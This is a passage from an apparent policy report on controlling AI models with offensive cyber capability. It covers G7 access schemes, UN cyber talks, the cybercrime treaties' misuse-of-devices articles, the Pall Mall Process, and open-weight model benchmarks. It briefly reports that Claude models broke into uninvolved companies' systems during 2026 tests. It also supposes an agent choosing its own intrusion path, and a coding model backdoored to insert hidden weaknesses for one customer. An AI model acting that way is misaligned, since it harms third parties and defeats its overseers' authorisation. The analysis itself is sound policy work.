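These officials objected to being excluded, or concluded that they needed models of their own. They did not argue that Mythos 5 was safe enough for unrestricted export. But the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions. Leading critics said the order had weakened collective defence. Allied governments might well support a control on such models if it gave their own agencies access.

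At Evian, leaders discussed an arrangement of roughly that kind, which iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* calls a "trusted partners" scheme. It would let G7 countries use advanced American models to build defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, expected progress on access within weeks. No agreed terms appear to be public, and ENISA's wait until September suggests progress was slow.

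### The cryptography findings

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies say they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

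The US government briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

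The NSA also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg in December. The companies do not announce a pause in their joint statement. They say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

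An export rule would have worked poorly here. A useful control list entry has to describe the controlled item, so it would have named the weak algorithms and shown hostile research teams where to look. A licence requirement could have stopped the companies from sending their methods abroad, but it would not have replaced any vulnerable encryption. Private briefings let officials prepare to replace it without revealing the weakness. Britain's confirmation also gave the public some independent assurance, which the two AI companies could not have provided alone.

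Secrecy only protects temporarily, though. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory might find them too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

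The private channel also leaves out most of the people who rely on the encryption. Washington may have briefed other allies, but no public record shows that it did. A bank in Nairobi may use the same algorithms as one in London but have only the public warnings to guide it. Outside cryptographers cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. They could check Anthropic's separate results on lattice cryptography, which the company published on 30 November. An expert panel found that those results did not break the new US standards.

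The public record is also an incomplete basis for judging governments. Before December, outsiders had little reason to suspect that officials were dealing with these weaknesses at all. The case is good evidence that governments act confidentially on AI findings, but it does not show that they have a private policy on exports of the models themselves.

### A coalition with published terms

The German Marshall Fund's analysis proposes a middle course between private channels and the existing export control regimes: a smaller coalition that could agree on access standards, safety requirements and coordinated controls. It argues that the existing regimes cannot keep up with AI because they have broad membership, decide by consensus and update their control lists slowly. The United States develops the most powerful models, but Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have important parts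 of the chip supply chain, so it would need their help to make controls work.

Such a coalition would avoid Russia's veto, and ENISA would at least know what it had to do to qualify. The main difficulty is that Washington would have to give up some of its freedom to act alone. A shared forum would be of little use to allies if Washington could repeat the June order without consulting them.

A coalition of allies would also exclude China, whose developers publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Bitter makes a similar objection to the G7's claim to speak for everyone on frontier AI. The United States and China agreed in May to resume talks on AI safety, paused since 2024, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Those talks could cover the Chinese models that an allied agreement would miss, but the other allies would not take part.

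### Models A and B among allies

Suppose an American company develops Model A, and Poland's cybersecurity agency wants a version with fewer safeguards to test its own networks. The agency would have to persuade the company to admit it to a partner programme, and the US government could still block its access with another order. None of the joint texts gives the agency a right to use Model A or obliges Poland to keep the model from anyone else.

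Both the agency and the attackers it is worried about could download Model B without permission. If the model found a weakness in widely used encryption, the person running it would decide whether to warn a government, sell the discovery or exploit the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their findings within a small group partly because nobody outside it had the models that produced them.

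## The United Nations and the cybercrime treaties

Most governments belong to none of the allied groups that warned of AI-assisted attacks in 2026, but nearly all have a seat at the United Nations. In July 2025, UN members agreed on a text that names AI-generated malware as a threat, but they have not agreed to limit who may receive a model that can write it. The closest binding rules are in two cybercrime treaties, only one of which is in force, that require governments to punish people who supply hacking tools for criminal use.

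### The working group's report of July 2025

Between 2021 and 2025, a working group open to all UN members discussed the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers and networks. The General Assembly wrote the group's mandate at the end of 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the rapid adoption of AI after that release as part of the background to the talks.

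On 11 July 2025 the group adopted the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). The report's section on threats states that large language models and generative models have "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, for example through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. This statement is a formal flag, the third step on the five-step scale, and came nine months before a model first completed one of the UK's cyber ranges. Because the group decided by consensus, any member, including the United States, China and Russia, could have blocked the statement.

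But the wording is cautious. Many sentences in the section begin with "States noted" or "States expressed concern", while the sentence on AI malware begins with "It was also noted", which often signals weaker support in UN drafting. The same paragraph describes technologies as "neutral in and of themselves". States also seem to have had in mind AI that helps unskilled people carry out attacks, since they did not mention systems that attack on their own.

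Their other remarks on AI were general. They wanted AI systems and training data to be safe and secure, and they linked AI and cloud computing to the growing importance of data protection.

None of these passages discusses the spread of AI models between states. The closest is the preceding paragraph, on the growing market for "commercially-available ICT intrusion capabilities", in practice products such as spyware. States were concerned that governments and private groups could obtain these capabilities so easily, and that their spread might cause unintended escalation. An AI model that can break into networks could fit the description, but states did not connect the two paragraphs.

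They also attached the condition that measures against this market should not reduce the ability of states, "in particular developing countries", to obtain and use ICT tools for lawful purposes. A government that cannot train its own frontier model could cite this condition against an export licensing system that kept such models from its network defenders.

### The Global Mechanism

The General Assembly endorsed the report, and the talks now continue in a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists the body's first plenary for 20–24 July 2026 and the first meetings of its two thematic groups from 7 December. One group will deal with specific security problems and the other with capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, laws and institutions they need.

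AI will probably get more attention in the Global Mechanism than it did in the working group, because a permanent body can add subjects as they arise. The working group never took up AI as a subject of its own, but its mandate covered "existing and potential threats", and the paragraph on AI malware came in under that heading. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis written after the July plenary, therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the group had no mandate to address AI.

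Some members have already asked the Mechanism to address AI. EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, lists the cybersecurity implications of AI among the EU's priorities for practical work. Thailand wanted the capacity-building group to prioritize advanced threats, including AI, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Neither asked for limits on who may have a model. The Mechanism has so far only held meetings, which puts it on the fourth step.

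### Military AI, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN deals with AI on two tracks, one military and one civilian. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain. Members affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and risks of military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution concerns military AI as a whole, which includes a cyber command's models. It belongs on the fourth step because it requests a study. Russia and North Korea voted against it, but the Assembly decides by majority. The Assembly's resolutions on such subjects are only recommendations.

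The General Assembly began the civilian track in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which created a 40-member scientific panel and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly limited both to "the non-military domain", so the panel could study how a criminal gang used a model but not how a military cyber command used the same one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, with a case study on the "dangerous cybercapabilities" of frontier models that names Anthropic's Mythos. The panel reports that advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending two malformed packets. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a section of code that automated tools had run five million times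 without detecting it. Developers of the Firefox browser made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using such models.

The panel discusses the spread of models more directly than the working group did. It warns that nobody can withdraw an open model after release, and that someone might use one to generate sophisticated malware automatically. It rates developers' ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. It also says that access to models is increasingly a question of international policy.

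The panel does not discuss which states should be able to obtain a dangerous model. Its mandate is to inform policy without recommending any, so it could hardly have proposed an export rule. It also worries about countries that cannot get the best models, and warns that most UN members depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. It suggests that wider access to computing power would reduce the "coercive power" of countries able to cut off that access.

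The report is a study, which is the fourth step. It identifies AI cyber offence clearly enough to count as a formal flag, but the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and state that nothing in the report represents the UN's official position. According to a United Nations press release (2026), governments were to hear the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and a full report will follow in 2027. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chairs the Dialogue, also chairs the Global Mechanism, so the findings have at least one direct route into the security talks.

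### The 2015 norm on malicious tools

The UN already has something like a non-proliferation rule for hacking tools. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under norm (i), states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain so that people can trust the ICT products they buy. They should also try to stop the spread of "malicious ICT tools and techniques" and the use of harmful hidden functions, such as a backdoor that a manufacturer builds into its routers.

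Whether the norm covers a general-purpose AI model depends mainly on the word "malicious". There are good arguments for a broad reading. The phrase "tools and techniques" is wide, and a model that writes working exploits on request literally spreads both. Unlike the Wassenaar entries, the norm has no test of what a tool was designed for. In the 2025 report, states also proposed safeguards under this norm for the development, transfer and export of commercial intrusion capabilities, even though they accepted that such products have lawful uses. If a lawful use does not put spyware outside the norm, it should not automatically exclude a model either.

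The narrower reading fits the text better. An ordinary model is no more malicious than a compiler, and the members' description of technologies as neutral suggests that they judge a tool malicious by its purpose or use. The norm's first part is about trust in products, so the norm was probably meant to cover tampered equipment and purpose-built malware. In 2025, states discussed both AI malware and norm (i) in the same report but did not apply the norm to AI malware.

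Norm (i) probably covers a model trained specifically for attacks, but not a general model that happens to be good at them. A government could still use the norm to justify asking developers for safeguards, since safeguards limit the malicious tools a model produces without restricting the model itself.

The wording on hidden functions applies more easily to AI. A developer could train a coding model to insert subtle weaknesses whenever it works for a particular customer, which would be a harmful hidden function even if the model otherwise behaved normally. But this would endanger the model's users, whereas autonomous cyberattacks mainly endanger other people.

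The norm is non-binding and addressed to governments, so it places no legal duty on the developer of Model A or Model B. A government that wanted to follow it could ask Model A's developer to screen foreign customers at any time, but it would have to act on Model B before the developer published the weights.

### Why UN members have not gone further

UN members have disagreed for years about whether cyberspace needs new binding law. They were so divided in 2018 that the General Assembly created two parallel bodies, a working group backed by Russia and an expert group backed by the United States, according to MP-IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*. The Global Mechanism has reunited the talks, but members still disagree about the need for new law.

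Russia still wants a treaty. Its delegation emphasised the need for legally binding agreements at the July plenary, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that took part as a non-governmental organisation. China has also long supported new rules, and in 2011 it joined Russia in proposing an international code of conduct for information security. The EU and its allies generally consider existing international law and the 11 norms sufficient and want states to implement them.

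Many developing countries care more about capacity building. In July, Zimbabwe asked for help without conditions that does not create technological dependence, according to the United Nations transcript. Suriname said it needs to protect its new offshore oil and gas industry with limited money and staff. Governments in this position have good reason to want defensive AI tools and to distrust rules that let a few exporting countries decide who gets them.

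In the 2025 report, members compromised on the disagreement. They noted "the possibility of future elaboration of additional binding obligations, if appropriate", and discussed whether existing law has gaps.

None of these camps is a natural sponsor for a UN rule on exporting AI models. Western governments run most of the world's export licensing but do not want a new treaty. Russia wants a treaty but has vetoed new dual-use listings at Wassenaar. Developing countries mostly want more access to technology. These positions explain the lack of a rule better than inattention does, since members have discussed both AI malware and the trade in hacking tools.

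The Mechanism decides by consensus, which makes the problem worse because any member can block a decision. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that Iran and Russia asked for changes to the proposed agenda in March 2026, and that the session ended without agreement on it or on who would help run the thematic groups. By the end of July, members had adopted agendas for two years of plenaries but were still arguing about the appointments.

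Any member state can also veto the participation of an outside organisation without giving a reason. Members blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, according to EU Cyber Direct. This matters for AI because companies and research groups do much of the testing, and most governments have no testing institute of their own.

The Mechanism's permanence may also slow it down, because it can always return to a subject the next year. The old working group had to agree on a report before its mandate ran out. The Mechanism has one plenary week and one week of thematic meetings a year, with a review conference every fifth year. If models keep improving at the pace Britain's AI Security Institute has measured, they will be far more capable at each plenary than at the last.

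The mandates also cover different parts of the subject. The Mechanism deals with threats to international security, so it considers ordinary crime only when that crime is serious enough to affect relations between states. The scientific panel cannot examine military uses, and the cybercrime treaties concern offences by people and companies. When a company in one country transfers a powerful general model to the government of another, the transfer touches on all of these mandates but is not the main subject of any of them.

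### Misuse of devices in the two treaties

The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001, which has been in force since 2004. The convention's parties include the United States, Japan and most European countries, but not Russia or China. The General Assembly adopted the second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, after a process that Russia started.

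Both contain an article on "misuse of devices", article 6 in the Budapest Convention and article 11 in the UN one, in very similar terms. Each party must make it a crime to produce, sell, import, distribute or otherwise make available certain hacking tools, or to possess them for criminal use. Prosecutors have to prove two main things:

- The tool is a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the treaty's basic offences, such as breaking into a system, intercepting data or disrupting a network.
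- The supplier or owner intends that someone will use it to commit such an offence.

Each article also makes clear that it does not apply to tools for purposes such as authorised security testing.

The Budapest Convention's offence covers tools designed "primarily" for crime, a compromise explained in the official commentary. Limiting the offence to tools designed exclusively for crime would have made it almost impossible to prove, while covering every tool a criminal might use would have made guilt depend on intent alone. The drafters expected their wording to exclude most dual-use tools. Germany's Constitutional Court held similarly in 2009 that a program does not fall under the German version of the offence merely because it is suitable for an attack.

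For AI models, these articles are narrower than export controls because they require criminal intent, while a licence requirement can apply to an honest seller. They are broader in other respects. "Making available" can include renting out a tool over the internet, which export law has struggled to cover. The articles also have no exemption for files that anyone can download, so someone who posts a hacking tool publicly for criminals to use can be guilty.

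Countries can go further than the treaties require. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it in a computer crime. Such a belief is easier to prove than intent, and this could matter to a developer who releases a model after tests have shown how well it attacks networks. The Budapest Convention also lets a party do less by opting out of most of the article, but the party must still punish the sale or distribution of stolen passwords and similar access data.

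Neither article was written for software that acts without instructions. In the 2026 incidents, models broke into real systems during tests without their developers intending it. The basic offence of illegal access also requires intent, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict anyone for these break-ins under the treaty definitions. The treaties apply only to conduct "without right", which leaves room for hacking that a government has lawfully authorised. They therefore do little to stop a company from supplying an attack model to a foreign intelligence service.

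The Budapest Convention belongs on the second step of the five-step scale because it requires its parties to punish the supply of something close to AI tools for cyberattacks. The UN convention would also belong on that step if it entered into force.

### The UN convention's slow start

The UN Cybercrime Convention may take years to enter into force. It needs 40 ratifications and has three, although 96 countries have signed it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The signatories include Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of EU members, but not the United States.

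Even Russia has not finished ratifying the convention. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that the government plans to send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations whose extent is not yet known. Russia originally wanted the treaty to also cover offences such as "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities".

The convention would have a treaty body, a conference of its parties. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments failed to agree on the conference's rules of procedure in January 2026, mainly because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental organisations.

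Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol, which could in principle create an offence aimed at AI attack tools. Propp expects Russia to use the meeting to promote controls on information instead, and governments that fear this have reason to resist any protocol. The Budapest Convention could cover AI models more easily, without being amended. Its committee of parties has issued guidance notes that apply the 2001 text to newer threats such as botnets and ransomware, and it could do the same for AI models.

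### Models A and B under the cybercrime treaties

Whether the misuse-of-devices articles apply depends on design and intent, not on Model A's compute or Model B's ranking. The table applies the treaties' minimum wording to six cases.

| What someone does | Mainly designed or adapted for crime? | Criminal intent? | Misuse of devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's developer sells API access abroad | No | No | No |
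| B's developer publishes the weights | No | No | No |
| A gang trains B to attack networks and sells the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gang keeps its version on a server and rents out access | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A security firm trains B in the same way for authorised tests | Arguable | No | No |
| A criminal downloads the ordinary version of B to attack a hospital | No | Yes | No |

In the last case, the criminal commits other offences once the attack begins, and national laws on attempts or conspiracy may apply earlier. But possessing B is not itself misuse of a device, because its developer did not design it mainly for crime. As general models get better at hacking, criminals will have less need for a specialised version, and these articles will apply less often.

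It may also be hard to prove what a modified model is for, since two groups could publish almost identical files for different purposes and only one of them be guilty. If the gang described its version of B as a penetration testing product, prosecutors would need other evidence, such as its advertisements, its choice of customers or its training data.

The treaties may be more useful after an attack. Both let investigators in one country ask another to preserve and hand over electronic evidence. If someone used Model A to break into a bank in Nairobi, Kenyan police could seek the developer's records of the account and its requests, provided that Kenya and the developer's country were parties to the same treaty. If the attacker ran Model B on their own computer, no developer would have such records, and the police would have to find the computer.

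## The Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools

The cybercrime treaties do little about companies that sell hacking tools to governments. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with that trade. It brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together at conferences and has so far produced two voluntary codes, one for governments and one for industry. The code for governments includes a warning about AI, but most of its commitments make sense only for a seller who knows the customer.

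### The market in intrusion tools

The process deals with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, describes as an umbrella term for spyware, software vulnerabilities, hackers-for-hire and related technologies. In a typical sale, a company supplies a police force with a system that silently breaks into a phone and copies its messages. The company may have bought the exploit from a broker, who bought it from a researcher. The process counts all four as part of the market, along with resellers and investors. It does not cover tools that governments develop for themselves.

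British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools. SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks* reports that the targets now include bankers and wealthy executives as well as journalists and dissidents. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, has identified 48 governments that pursue exiles and refugees abroad, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware.

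### Who takes part

Infosecurity Magazine's *Governments and Tech Giants Unite Against Commercial Spyware* reports that 25 countries, the African Union, the Gulf Cooperation Council and 14 companies joined at the first conference, in London. The companies included Google, Microsoft and Meta, which also develop AI models but presumably came because spyware vendors attack their products and users.

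Vendors of commercial hacking tools have mostly been absent from the process. The Record noted in 2025 that industry participants such as NCC Group and Thales do not sell the kinds of services that cause concern. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process will not consult companies under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating states. This keeps a company like NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, from using the talks to repair its reputation, but also leaves out some of the firms whose conduct most needs to change.

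Israel and India, where important vendors are based, were still not participating in July 2026, and neither was Spain. By late April 2025, 25 governments had supported the code for states, not including China or Russia. All were European except Ghana, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Some participants have complained that Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access to commercial hacking tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

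### The 2025 code for states

According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), 45 states and international organisations attended the second conference, in Paris in April 2025, for which governments had negotiated the code. Twenty-one governments supported the code at the time, and 27 do now. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) calls the text "voluntary and non-binding".

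On export licensing, supporters commit to considering whether a buyer might use a tool for repression or serious human rights abuses. They should license each export only for a specific user and a defined lawful purpose, without hindering legitimate cybersecurity work. They also agree to explore updating national and multilateral control lists to cover intrusion tools properly. Russia could block such an update at Wassenaar, whose list already has entries on intrusion software, but the supporters could still change their own lists.

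The procurement commitments rely on governments' power as customers. Under them, officials should assess how vendors behave and consider both excluding irresponsible ones from public contracts and requiring vendors to check who their other customers are. For a company that depends on government contracts, exclusion could do more damage than a refused export licence.

Under the commitments on oversight of governments' own hacking, officials should record who authorised each use of a tool, and a court, legislature or other independent authority should be able to review that use. Governments should also encourage vendors to secure their tools against leaks, and try to prevent former government hackers from selling their skills irresponsibly.

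Nobody checks whether governments follow the code. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that without an accountability mechanism the code is "a mere declaration of intent". She doubts that governments will accept one, because many see commercial hacking tools as important to their national security.

### What the process has said about AI

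The code mentions AI once, in its preface, where the supporting governments recognise that AI can improve cyber defence but also that new technologies such as AI are "likely to increase the availability of cyber intrusion tools and services". They expect the threat from irresponsible use to grow and the tools to become "more difficult to monitor and regulate".

This is a formal flag, the third step on the five-step scale. It came early, a year before a model first completed a UK cyber range and three months before the UN working group's report. But the governments described AI only as an influence on the market. They did not say that a model could itself be an intrusion tool, and none of the commitments that follow mentions AI. They promised to keep the code up to date as threats develop, so they could add a commitment on AI without writing a new code.

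The third conference, in November 2026, produced guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools. Fourteen of the 43 countries present endorsed them, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). The guidelines call on companies to vet customers, monitor who can use their tools, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. They carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply has to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

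Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that AI's possible effect on the process was a key topic at the conference. The French Foreign Ministry said that participants would continue their work as AI, "the growing automation of certain functions" and new business models raise new questions. The ministry therefore treated AI as a subject for future work, seven months after the first UK range result. Neither Starks nor Martin describes a provision on AI in the guidelines, but their news reports are short and could have left one out.

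### Is a laboratory that sells API access a vendor?

Suppose the developer of Model A, the closed-weight model, sells API access to customers around the world. Export law is hard to apply to these sales because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The Pall Mall code does not have this problem because it covers services as well as products. One of its commitments is to define who may "offer, sell, rent and use" intrusion tools. The code also does not require, as Wassenaar does, that software be specially designed or modified for intrusion.

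It is harder to say whether a company that sells a general-purpose assistant belongs to the intrusion market. The code describes that market as made up of "cyber intrusion companies" and the people around them, and few would use that phrase for a company whose customers mostly use its assistant to write emails and computer programs. But the British Foreign Office said the industry guidelines should also provide clarity for businesses operating "peripherally to the industry". That could reasonably include a company whose model can write working exploits.

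Whether selling access to an AI model counts as selling a hacking tool probably depends on the particular sale. An accountancy firm that subscribes to Model A is not buying an intrusion tool. An intelligence service that pays for a version without the usual safeguards, to break into foreign networks, is buying much the same thing that a spyware vendor sells. The NSA has reportedly tested Anthropic's Mythos models for digital espionage as well as defence, so sales of this second kind are a realistic prospect. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 for approved security testers, which falls somewhere between the two.

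### Is a publisher of open weights a vendor?

Model B's developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The code defines proliferation as "uncontrolled dissemination" that greatly increases both access to intrusion tools and the potential for their irresponsible use. This definition fairly describes releasing the weights of a model that can break into networks unaided.

But the process is about commercial tools, and B's developer gives the model away. The release could still be commercial, because the developer may well profit indirectly, for example by selling hosting or technical support. However, it has no buyer or contract, and the commitments mostly rely on one or the other. The table applies the main commitments from the code and the industry guidelines to both developers, assuming that governments decided to treat the two models as intrusion tools.

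| Commitment or recommendation | Model A, sold through an API | Model B, published for download |
|---|---|---|
| License exports only for a named user and a lawful purpose | Workable for a government agency, but not for millions of ordinary customers | Impossible, because anyone can be the user |
| Exclude irresponsible vendors from public contracts | Effective if the developer wants government business | Weak, because governments can use the model without buying it |
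| Vet customers and monitor access | The developer can do both | The developer can do neither after release |
| Stop sales and support when serious misuse is likely | The developer can close an account the same day | The developer can only withhold updates and help |
| Secure the tool against leaks | Applies to theft of the weights | Irrelevant once the weights are public |
| Publish a process for disclosing vulnerabilities | Applies to flaws the developer finds | Applies in the same way |

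Model A's developer could follow the guidelines more easily than a traditional vendor. Access Now, a digital rights group, told Starks that campaigners had wanted mandatory "kill switches" in intrusion tools. Spyware that runs on a customer's own equipment needs a built-in kill switch, but an API provider can cut off the customer's access.

For Model B, the commitments mainly cover what other people do with it. A firm that built a phone-hacking agent around B and sold it to police forces would be an ordinary vendor, whatever it had paid for the model. But a government that downloaded B and trained it for its own hackers might fall outside the process altogether, because it would have developed the tool itself. As open models improve, more governments could do this and avoid both the vendors and any standards the vendors follow.

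Autonomous AI agents raise a different problem for the oversight commitments. An official can authorise an attack on a named target and record the decision, as the code recommends, but if an AI agent then chooses its own path, nobody can say in advance which systems it will enter. In the 2026 tests, Claude models broke into the systems of companies that were not involved. A government that took the code seriously would need firm technical limits on which systems such an agent could enter, and logs detailed enough for a judge to follow.

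### Should the process cover AI models?

The main argument for including them is that models could replace much of what vendors sell. If an agency can cheaply rent a model that can find a way into a network, a code that applies only to spyware firms will cover a shrinking part of the trade. Customers whom responsible vendors turn away could also use a model instead. The code's supporters expected something like this when they wrote that AI would make intrusion tools more available.

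The process also has practical advantages over the export control regimes. It covers remote services, Russia cannot veto its texts, and several large AI developers have been involved from the start. Leading laboratories already vet some customers and monitor use, but each sets its own rules. With a shared standard, a body such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could find out what it must do to qualify for access to a restricted model. The standard could also discourage laboratories from winning government customers by vetting them less strictly than their rivals do.

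But defenders need the same abilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes intrusion tools as able "to both strengthen and undermine global cybersecurity", and this is even truer of general AI models. Firefox's developers, for example, fixed far more security flaws once they began using advanced models. Checks on who may use a model for such work would be a minor nuisance for a large security company, but an independent researcher, a volunteer who maintains free software or a hospital with two IT staff might have no credentials, and would wait longer or give up.

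Researchers have reason to take this seriously, because the process already treats them as part of the industry. The organisers' consultation on the guidelines invited "vulnerability researchers, exploit developers, and other stakeholders", according to techUK (2025), a British trade association. In the code, governments promise to define legitimate security research, including penetration testing and programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. Good definitions would remove much of the burden. But the 2013 Wassenaar entries also had well-intentioned defenders, and fixing their wording took four years.

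The developers most likely to follow voluntary rules already restrict access to their models. Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose government has not supported the code, could ignore the rules. A criminal turned away by a company that restricts access could download a slightly weaker model instead. A defender who was turned away could do the same, but would then have a worse tool than before.

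A wider scope might harm the process. Paulus credits its progress to a small group of like-minded states working on a narrow problem, and general-purpose AI is a broader one. Only about half as many governments endorsed the industry guidelines as had supported the code for states. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, told Starks that the process needs to show results soon to keep its support. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, argues that the process already normalises spyware by setting terms for its use. If governments wrote standards for buying AI attack tools, they could normalise those too.

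Governments could avoid most of these drawbacks with a limited extension, applying the commitments only to versions of a model that a developer has adapted for intrusion or supplies with reduced safeguards to military, police or intelligence customers. Ordinary API access and defensive research would be unaffected. Those sales already resemble the spyware trade, with few customers and large contracts, so vetting and authorisation are practical. The extension would not stop a criminal from jailbreaking Model A or downloading Model B, but it would stop a vendor from escaping the code by replacing its human hackers with a model.

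## Whether export rules can contain a capability carried by software

The Pall Mall codes cannot stop a criminal who downloads Model B, and none of the export rules described so far would reliably do so either. Governments have tried to control chips, model weights, access to a running model, purpose-built hacking tools, and know-how. How much any of these controls can achieve depends partly on how soon an open-weight model matches the best closed ones, a lag that several institutes measured in 2026.

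### Five objects of control

| Object | Where someone can check | Who can get around the check | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | At shipment, and later at the data centre | Smugglers, and anyone who needs only a few chips | Low, except for countries that want to train their own models |
| Weights | On the developer's servers, before the first copy leaves | Thieves, and everyone once the weights are public | An organisation that must keep its data in-house cannot run the model |
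| Access | At sign-up and at each request | People with false accounts, resold access or a jailbreak | High and immediate, because many blocked requests are legitimate |
| Purpose-built tools | At the sale | Anyone who builds the same tool around a general model | Licensing work for firms that sell security testing |
| Know-how | When someone sends, teaches or publishes it | Anyone who can read a published fix or question a model | High for researchers, who depend on sharing |

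Chips are the hardest of the five to copy, but buyers can still smuggle them. In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand to build its Kimi K3 model, Quartz (2026) reported. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, evading the controls helped Moonshot build what was then the best open-weight model at hacking.

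Chip controls barely affect the use of a finished model, and open-weight models also make that use cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It puts the same attempt at about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

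Know-how is the hardest thing for export rules to contain. Makers of open-source software publish their security fixes, and a careful reader can tell from a fix where the flaw was. No licensing office could vet everyone who reads these fixes, and AI models can now read them to find the flaws.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on its cyber ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI therefore put the delay at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges and a model may stall for lack of persistence rather than hacking skill.

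The US testing body CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. But a gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures how powerful an exploit a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Claude Mythos Preview, released two months earlier, scored 57%.

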